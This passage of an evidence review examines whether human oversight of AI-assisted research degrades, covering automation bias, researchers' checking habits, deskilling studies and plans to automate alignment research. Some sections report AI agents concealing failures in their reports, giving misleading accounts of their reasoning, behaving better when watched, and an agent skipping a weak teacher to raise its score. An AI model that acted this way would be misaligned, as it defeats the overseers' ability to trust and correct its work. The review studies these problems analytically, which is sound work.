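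The OpenAI study suggests that the division of work between scientists and AI is less clear-cut than the withdrawn paper implied. Scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring broad directions, but when developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. According to 智东西, scientists asked for research questions in 23% of all messages about ideas, asked for improvements to an existing idea in 36%, and supplied a specific question for ChatGPT to work on in 35%.

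In many of these conversations, then, the person came up with the idea and AI at least partly judged it, which would be a different problem for oversight. A researcher who asks one assistant for ideas and another to rank them may do little inventing or judging. These records can't show how often this happens, because OpenAI used software to classify the messages without reading them, and scientists also think and talk to colleagues outside the chat. According to 许, Liao also considers it an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in final papers.

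Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. It draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. The interviewees know the technology well, but their view is a forecast about research agents, not a measurement of how scientists' work has changed.

In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most respondents said AI had broadened research agendas and given them more access to ideas from other fields. Yet about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. The answer about safer projects is only an impression, but it fits Qian and colleagues' finding that grant proposals with more AI text were closer to what agencies had recently funded.

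### Do people with good judgement benefit most?

The sound evidence on who benefits comes from other kinds of work and mostly points in the opposite direction to the withdrawn study's claim. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI ideas helped the less creative writers most. Holzner and colleagues found a clear creative gain for laypeople but none for people in academia or business. Good judgement could matter far more to a chemist than to a writer, though, because a chemist may waste months testing a poor suggestion in the laboratory, while a writer who picks one wastes a few minutes.

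In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) use a theoretical model that divides scientists into ordinary ones and experts in AI. They conclude that better AI raises productivity more when a larger share are experts. Their model does not test Toner-Rodgers's claim that knowledge of materials, rather than of AI, separated the scientists who gained from those who did not. The survey by Bao and colleagues is more relevant because thousands of scientists rated AI hypotheses in their own fields, but it recorded which hypotheses they preferred, not whether they could identify the true ones.

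There is even less evidence to replace the claim about job satisfaction. Gil's remark about a riot suggests that scientists value AI, but people can depend on a tool and still enjoy their work less.

A study could test all these claims by assigning an AI tool to laboratories at random, recording how scientists spent their time before and after, and counting what they discovered. To measure judgement, it would also have to test some of the candidates that scientists rejected. The better judge in the earlier example would look very successful because she found six working materials, but she missed another four among the 80 candidates she never tried.

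## Do people judge what AI gives them, or accept it?

People often accept what AI gives them, even when it is wrong and they could have found the mistake. Researchers have shown this in experiments with ordinary people and doctors by planting errors in AI advice. How often it happens in everyday research is much less certain, because nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. Researchers can survey people about how much they check, or use usage records to see how often they reply to the AI, but neither method measures how many errors get through.

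### Why a reliable system gets less checking

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which machines did the routine work and a person watched for faults. People do this job badly because nobody can concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. The job may also be impossible. If engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can judge whether a decision looks acceptable but can't reliably tell whether it is right.

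Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. The more a system does by itself, the less ready its overseer is to step in. Loss of skill explains part of this, but people who only watch can lose track of what the system is doing even when their skills are intact.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In one well-known design, participants did two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. They overlooked many of these faults, especially if the system's reliability had stayed constant, but did well when monitoring the gauges was their only job.

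Competing tasks matter because attention is limited. Someone who neglects the steering sees the aircraft drift at once, while neglecting the gauges usually has no visible effect. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. People do not fully control their attention, so telling them to check everything may change their intentions more than their behavior. Some participants followed the system even after looking at the reading that contradicted it.

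An example shows why experience doesn't correct the habit. Suppose an AI assistant sends a researcher 1,000 analyses in a year, and ten contain an error. She checks 200 of them, chosen at random, and catches every error in those she checks. She will find about two of the ten errors and miss about eight.

The year looks like a success to her. She found errors in only two of the 200 analyses she checked, and the eight errors she missed caused no trouble that she could trace to them. The checks took ten minutes each, or more than 33 hours in total. If she checks only a tenth of the analyses next year, she will find about one error in 100 checks. She will then miss nine errors out of ten instead of eight, though the assistant will seem just as reliable as before.

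### What happens when the advice is wrong

Mitchell and colleagues list "cognitive surrender" among the newer terms for the effects of relying on AI. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using short problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

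Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern. Lack of ability can't be the whole explanation, since anyone who can add can check the 10-cent answer.

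Doctors have much more relevant knowledge and practice at making decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered the average score on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

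Experience seems to give some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious breast X-rays looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%.

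Explanations from an AI may not help people catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without help. A deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by about 11 points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, and these were sometimes plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis. Their accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the small difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

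These trials count real mistakes, so they are the best evidence on this question, but they differ from a research project in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The AI was wrong far more often than a tool that people choose to keep using, so participants had more reason than usual to be suspicious. But they also had less reason to be careful, since no patient was at risk, and they couldn't order another test or take more time to decide.

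### When is it reasonable to accept without checking?

Accepting advice is often sensible. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people gained 25 points when the assistant was right and lost 15 when it was wrong. If those gains and losses held at any error rate, access to the assistant would raise a person's average score as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, because 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625. Someone who "surrendered" completely to an assistant that was right 99% of the time would do very well.

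The reply is stronger when the system is more accurate than the person checking it. Suppose the researcher with 1,000 analyses judges 95% of them correctly. She will object to nine or ten of the ten faulty analyses, but also to about 50 of the 990 sound ones. If her changes fix the faulty analyses but introduce errors into the sound ones, the year ends with about 50 errors, compared with ten if she had accepted everything.

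This is a good argument against overruling the AI at every disagreement, but a weaker one against checking its work. She could instead set aside the 59 or so disputed analyses and have someone rerun them with an independent method. If the reruns were reliable, fewer than one error would remain on average, and almost 95% of the analyses would need no more work. A fallible checker can still be useful if her objection leads to a second look. If one missed error does as much harm as 100 needless delays, the 59 reruns are well worth the delay.

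The reply also depends on somebody knowing how accurate the system is. For medical images or riddles, researchers can compare the AI's answers with known ones. For the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, there may be no answer key, so a long run without complaints could mean that the AI is right or that nobody can recognise its errors. A good record on old tasks is also weak evidence of accuracy on new ones if the new ones are harder for the AI.

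The reply fails most clearly when the system's honesty is in doubt. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports or give misleading accounts of their reasoning. An alignment researcher can't justify skipping the check on whether such an agent is trustworthy by assuming that it is. If a model behaves better when it expects scrutiny, she can infer little about its unchecked work, even from a perfect record on the work she has checked.

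### What workers say about their own checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI tools. Each participant described three real tasks, and the researchers kept 936 of them. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically, how confident they were in themselves and in the AI, and whether AI had made various kinds of thinking easier or harder.

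Workers reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. They reported less of it when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were confident that they could do it themselves or evaluate the result. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds that a worker reported critical thinking, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%.

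General trust in AI made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for people's confidence in the particular task. This fits what participants wrote. One asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and "just never thought about it", because the task was simple. Others doubted their own ability and accepted the output by default. The second group is more worrying for the oversight of AI research, because the work overseers feel least able to judge most needs their scrutiny.

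Lee and colleagues conclude from the written answers that effort moves from doing a task to overseeing it. Workers spend less time finding information and more time verifying it, for example. The ratings support this only in part:

| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts and ideas | 72% | 4% |
| Understanding and organising them | 79% | 5% |
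| Applying them to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem into parts | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating quality | 55% | 16% |

People found evaluation harder with AI more often than any other activity, but more than half of the ratings still said it was easier. Effort fell for nearly all activities, and the fall was smallest for evaluation, but this doesn't show that people checked more than before. Less effort also doesn't necessarily mean less thought. Lee and colleagues point out that AI may have helped people think critically, or that participants may have confused the effort of the whole task with the effort of judging it.

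The reasons people gave for not thinking critically resemble the old findings about automation. Of the 319 participants, 83 mentioned trust in or reliance on AI, and 44 mentioned lack of time. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little left "to ponder over the result". Another 58 had trouble inspecting the answers, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. A marketing writer left verification to another part of the team. That works if those colleagues know the text hasn't been checked, but each side can easily assume that the other has checked it.

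The survey could not measure errors, since nobody knew whether the output people accepted was right. It also can't show that confidence in AI reduces thinking, because an easy, unimportant task gives people good reason both to trust the AI and to think less. The researchers first showed participants examples of critical thinking, which may have prompted some to remember doing it. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues doesn't show how many errors scientists find when they check AI output, either.

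Lee and colleagues also warn against treating similar work by people who use AI as a sign of weak critical thinking, as some researchers do. A person may examine an AI's text carefully, decide that it is good and leave it unchanged, and the finished text would look the same as if she had never read it.

### Do scientists follow up on the answers?

Usage records do not rely on people's memory. In the OpenAI study by Liao and colleagues, scientists often let ChatGPT propose broad research directions. According to 智东西, 68% of the scientists sent at least three messages about research ideas during the study. Accepting a direction matters because every later step depends on it. But the records do not show whether scientists compared the proposed directions with their own ideas.

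The study also found that, on average, scientists followed up on 31.8% of their requests to ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). A request counted as followed up if the scientist's next message about a scientific task in the same conversation, sent within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision. The messages came from about a month of use in August and September 2026.

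Scientists did not necessarily accept the other two-thirds. A scientist who asks for code may run it, see that it fails and fix it herself. She may look up the cited papers, show the answer to a colleague, or decide that it is useless and close the window. None of this counts as a follow-up. Only her next message can count, so returning to the answer after asking an unrelated question doesn't count either. And some requests, such as correcting the grammar of an email, hardly need a follow-up.

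A follow-up doesn't prove that she judged the answer either. She might ask for a revision, such as "Make it shorter", without checking whether the text is true. She might also ask ChatGPT whether its answer is correct and believe the reply. Scientists may therefore have checked the AI's work more or less often than the figure suggests.

The most informative result is that, within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that required more scientific expertise. This suggests that they don't accept all answers equally, which would be a reasonable way to divide limited attention if errors are more common in difficult work. But scientists may also have had to ask again because answers to difficult requests were less clear or less complete. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know which answers were wrong and whether scientists followed up on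 those more often than on the right ones.

Of the three authors on the study by Liao and colleagues, two work at OpenAI and the third is a paid contractor there. In its web summary, OpenAI says that scientists "stay involved even after delegating tasks to ChatGPT". The figure behind this claim could also be used to argue that scientists let two in three answers pass without comment, but it is thin evidence for either conclusion. The scientists in the study had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT, so they may be keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

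More than a quarter of the scientists used AI to assess manuscripts, according to 许, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. A reviewer who relies on the same kind of model as the author may miss the same errors. EconoTimes reports that 51.8% of survey respondents chose lack of time or staff as a limit on their research. People in the automation experiments checked least under these conditions.

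### More code, fewer comments

Software developers leave better evidence of checking than most scientists do. In open-source projects, a developer proposes a change to the shared code in a "pull request", and others can comment on individual lines before the project accepts, or merges, it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield used these comments to estimate how much attention people give to new code in AI projects (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). Their data cover 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026.

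By the end of that period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. This is a minimum, because developers don't have to disclose that they used it. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests with detected AI use, and to 46% for those without. These figures exclude accounts that use automated tools to submit very large numbers of pull requests.

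Comments per line may have fallen because people kept reviewing at about the same pace while the amount of code nearly tripled. Code increased by 183%, to 2.83 times the earlier amount, so an unchanged number of comments would leave about 35% as many per line. That is close to the measured 36%, though the match may be partly luck because the two measurements cover somewhat different sets of pull requests. Under this explanation, each line would get much less human attention even if no reviewer had become lazier or more trusting.

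Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention. A reviewer can read every line and have nothing to say, and only about a fifth to a quarter of ordinary pull requests had any comments on particular lines. AI tools may now catch small mistakes before a person sees the code, and some of the extra lines may be routine and need little discussion. Comments fell almost as much on code without detected AI use, which could mean much of it was AI-written too, or that review habits changed for other reasons. A before-and-after comparison like this can't separate these explanations.

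Formal approval changed much less. Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower when AI use was detected, but that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. Someone who counted only reviews would conclude that oversight of ordinary contributions was unchanged. For the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the review rate fell from about 50% to less than 30%. It fell less, typically to 40%, in projects that were active throughout.

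Bodkin and colleagues propose audits of whether developers understand their own work, so they have an interest in showing that understanding is at risk, but they call the decline only suggestive. They also note that open-source projects differ from the private work of the leading AI companies. Most of what we know about those companies comes from their own reports and a few candid employees. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person could supervise and approve work without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

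People who stop reading the code still judge it in other ways. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and will usually give the right answer. They fail when the test itself is flawed, as with the Anthropic agent that skipped the weak teacher to raise its score.

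## Does relying on AI erode the expertise that judging requires?

Relying on AI probably erodes expertise in people who are still learning a skill. For experts, the evidence is thinner and contradictory. Researchers who have forgotten how to check AI's work, or never learned, can't resume checking right away as those who had only stopped could.

Many studies test people just after taking AI away, when three different problems can look alike. People may do worse because they have suddenly lost a tool they were relying on, because they have lost a skill, or because they never learned it. These invented scores on a test of finding errors in code show the difference:

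| | Before using AI | First hour without it | Three days later, still without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary dip | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Deskilling | 80% | 65% | 66% |
| Failure to acquire skill | 30% | 35% | 36% |

A test in the first hour can't distinguish a dip from deskilling. The learner in the last row seems to have improved a little, and the problem is visible only when compared with a similar learner without AI who has reached 70% in the same period.

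### Fifteen minutes with an AI assistant

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some participants had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. People who had used it solved 57% of those problems, compared with 74% in the group that never had it, and they skipped more of them (20% against 11%).

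That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass this filter by copying from the AI. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, used a short test beforehand instead. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer clear. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

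This is unlikely to be deskilling, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. The AI group had practised less, and Liu and colleagues think its members had also come to expect immediate answers. The researchers did not test anyone again later, so the effect could have lasted minutes or days. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles, where people who requested AI help did worse once they no longer had it.

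### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The main evidence that AI deskills experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The tool marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the centres used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

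In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did with the tool off. The plausible range for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods.

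No group of doctors went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have far fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more. Adjusting for age group and sex left the result almost unchanged. A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the study has no data on how long their examinations took.

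The fall was also largest at the centres with the highest initial rates. We would expect this if those rates were high partly by luck, since rates tend to fall back towards the average after an unusually good three months.

The doctors' results with AI also raise doubts. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Yet the doctors in their own study found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. If only their unaided skill had declined, AI should have brought them back to at least their old level. This suggests that different patients or busier clinics explain part of the fall, although the doctors may also have become less attentive whether or not they were using AI.

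Even if AI caused the whole fall, doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which is closer to complacency than to a lost skill. In a letter under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) instead propose "skill reallocation", in which a doctor who leaves spotting growths to AI may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding how to treat a growth. They argue that this is dangerous only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the tool fails. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the original researchers call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

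A longer study found no deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes how Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. The doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline after they began using the tool. Those who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, even when working without AI, and those who had started lower stayed about the same.

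The editorial calls this "the first robust evidence" against deskilling, which overstates the strength of an observational study at one centre whose team included developers of the tool. But three years is a much better test of skill loss than three months. Neither study followed beginners.

### Accountants and programmers

Deskilling may take longer to appear than either colonoscopy study lasted. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system used no AI, but their forgetting is clearer evidence of deskilling than the Polish study's results. Lenharo also reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills to AI, but the survey did not measure their abilities.

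The newest evidence from software concerns a related problem, which is how well people understand programs they wrote with a language model. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) studied 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program by hand and another with a language model. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and, without warning, asked the participant to find them. On average, people found 11% more errors in the program they had written by hand, and finished 20% faster. Those who had relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

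These people had not lost any general skill, since the same person understood one program better than the other on the same occasion. For an overseer, the effect may be much the same as if she had lost skill, because she is less likely to find the error. But she would remedy it by studying this particular program rather than by practising programming. The programs were tiny, and the gap in understanding could be wider for large projects written by agents. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who built a website with a coding agent knew much less about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

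### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment on learning. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio to complete two tasks with it. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

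The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Lenharo. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails, which is close to what an overseer has to do. Access to AI did not make people clearly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. People without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them taught people the ideas the quiz tested.

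Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then let AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
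| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Let AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. Scores seem to depend on whether people tried to understand the code, not on who wrote it. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable, so the table does not prove that someone who delegated to the AI would have learned more by asking questions.

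More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as "mostly junior" in its own summary. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so failure to acquire skill is not only a problem for students. An experienced researcher who moves to a new topic in alignment has to learn it too, and knowing how to program or run experiments may not protect her from the same failure.

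The quiz came right after the tasks, so it measured what people learned in about half an hour. Evidence about longer periods is weaker. *PAUSE* (2026), which proposes a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, summarizes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they retained. Other changes in those years could have contributed.

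*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of practising with AI tended to improve more slowly, except for those linked to team lists for two elite contests. The paper attributes this exception to the contests' ban on AI, which it says selects people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice. Leading laboratories also select strictly, but their hiring offers the same protection only if it tests what candidates can do without AI.

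### Essays and brain activity

Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) appears often in discussions of skill loss. In the study, 54 people wrote essays over several sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those from the ChatGPT group wrote without it. The results of this group did not fully return to normal, which Kosmyna and colleagues call "cognitive debt".

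Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that a study of this kind needed about 159 participants. They also object that the researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical analyses without clearly explaining how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests can produce. A "significant connection" meant one that was stronger in one group than in another, so having fewer of them does not show that a brain was less active overall. The search-engine group was as able to quote its essays as the group that worked without help, so using an outside tool did not by itself impair memory.

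The objections seem strong enough to make the study weak evidence. Even without them, lower brain activity during a task would not show that anyone had lost a skill. Only the fourth session tested what people could do afterwards, and it was small and used essay prompts that participants had already seen.

### Do people's ideas recover when the AI is gone?

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,100 people on whether LLM help has after-effects on creativity. In the first, participants thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. Over three rounds, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, some saw seven strategies for inventing their own, and others had no help. Everyone then played a computer game for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without help.

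People who had seen ready-made ideas were not clearly less original afterwards than people without help, and their lists were about as varied. Those who had seen strategies were less original, and their ideas were more alike. This may be because people can reuse a strategy on the next problem, while an idea for using a shoe is little help in finding uses for a tire. If AI teaches every newcomer to alignment the same checklist for designing experiments, the checklist could shape their ideas long after they stop consulting AI.

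In the second experiment, people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Those who got hints from the AI later solved about 11 percentage points fewer problems than people who had never had help. Those who got the answers did not do clearly worse than people who had never had help.

Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin found the opposite, with people who asked for hints or explanations doing best. People in those studies chose how to use AI, whereas Kumar and colleagues assigned the hints at random. Asking for explanations may help less than it seems to, because better learners may be more likely to ask. But the hints in Kumar and colleagues' experiment were also long and unrequested, and participants could not ask the AI questions, so the experiment may only have tested bad coaching.

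*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), a smaller but longer study, followed 61 college students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. The ChatGPT users' work was more creative while they had the tool and returned to its earlier level when they worked alone on day 7 and day 30, so they had apparently lost no ability. Their ideas, however, remained more alike. With so few students this is tentative, but it suggests that homogenization can persist after people stop using the tool, even when their skills are intact.

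### Why did Go players improve?

Experience with the board game Go suggests that AI can also strengthen human judgement. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate the quality of each decision, by generating 58 billion alternative game patterns and comparing the chances of winning. After programs such as AlphaGo overtook the best players, professionals made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation. The two changes were associated.

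Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have improved" the players' decisions, because they compared periods before and after it appeared. They also measured the novelty of moves against earlier games, not against other players' games at the time. If every professional learned the same surprising opening from the same program, their moves would be more novel but more alike, as with the short stories Doshi and Hauser studied.

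Go's clear feedback probably helped. Every game ends in a win or a loss, so a player who copies a move without understanding it soon finds out, when the opponent gives an unexpected reply. Alignment research sometimes has a clear score, as in the benchmarks Chen and colleagues used, but a mistaken judgement about whether a model is honest may go unnoticed for years.

Professionals also have to play their official games without the program. They study with it beforehand, but choosing their own moves during the game keeps their skills in use and gives them a reason to learn. Elite programming contests work the same way. Research has no such rule, and a scientist can consult an AI assistant for every judgement she makes.

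Finally, Go players can study why a move works, even though the program doesn't explain it in words. They can try a different reply, see how the estimated chance of winning changes, and repeat this hundreds of times in an evening. A researcher can ask an AI assistant for its reasons, but the answer may be wrong, and testing it might take a week of experiments. Mathematicians come closer to the Go player's position when a computer can check their proofs, because they can change one step and see at once whether the rest still holds. Researchers have no similar way to test a decision about which safety problem deserves the next year of work.

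### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues believe that the problem reinforces itself, and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People lose skill as agents take over the work, and training on these people's careless approvals may then make the next agents even harder to oversee. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good sign that someone has examined the work and found it sound.

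Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the claim that people learn less when they delegate, but studies conflict on whether experts lose skills they already have. Mitchell and colleagues also cite EEG evidence from essay writing, which is among the weakest available. Most of this research is about people who hand over a task, not people who review one. The two programmers who questioned the AI about its code until they understood it had the best quiz scores, so careful oversight might be practice. Mitchell and colleagues would reply that agents produce far more than anyone can study so closely. If so, the danger comes from approving work without understanding it, which is a narrower claim than their slogan.

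People with weaker skills plausibly miss more of an AI's errors. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. But the experiment compared different people at one point in time. None of the studies described here followed the same overseers as their skills declined and counted the errors they missed.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the pages a search engine returns, but with an agent they authorize a series of actions. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The three-year colonoscopy study is some evidence for adaptation, but its tool only marked spots on a screen, and the doctor did the rest of the examination.

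The last step, from weakened raters to less trustworthy models, is the most speculative. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and gave good ratings to conversations that had left them with less accurate beliefs. This shows that human ratings can reward the wrong behaviour, but that could happen even if the raters' skills were intact. A direct test would train one copy of a model on ratings from people who still regularly do the work themselves and another on ratings from people who have long delegated it, then compare how many errors each copy hides. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that developers are replacing some human ratings with AI ratings. Weakened raters would then have less influence on models, but fewer people would be in a position to notice that something had gone wrong.

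## What do these findings mean for plans to automate alignment research?

Plans to automate alignment research rely on people's judgement to different degrees, so narrower ideas or lost skills would harm some plans more than others. The findings matter most where a person has to decide what to test and whether the tests are broad enough, and much less where a benchmark or a computer can check the answer. On problems with good benchmarks, AI agents have already found better training methods than those experienced researchers proposed.

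### What people do in each plan

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 post on an online forum about AI alignment, proposes the plan that keeps the person most involved in the work. It recommends base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. A researcher writes the beginning of an argument in a program called Loom, and the model continues it in several different ways. She deletes the continuations that go wrong, extends the promising ones and can return to any earlier point to try again. She supplies the goals and direction that a base model lacks.

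The post argues that the erratic output of base models is an advantage for researchers, who can throw away 19 bad continuations to get one good one, whereas an assistant for the public has to avoid bad answers. It also argues that a model can offer a fresh approach when a person is stuck, and that training it as an assistant narrows what people can get out of it. If so, working with a base model might widen a researcher's ideas. The creativity experiments can't settle this, because their participants used assistants such as ChatGPT or read ideas prepared in advance. Someone who chooses among a model's continuations could still anchor on them.

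Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a more ambitious path in 2022. Developers would first build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, then use it to help work out how to align systems far more capable than people. Joe Carlsmith defends this path in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that human researchers are slow and scarce, so they may not finish the safety work in time if AI greatly speeds up the rest of AI development.

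People could still keep some responsibility at that point. Carlsmith describes a research process that runs on its own while people evaluate the results and step in only when they see a problem. This arrangement would keep people from slowing the work down, but the automation experiments suggest they do this kind of monitoring badly.

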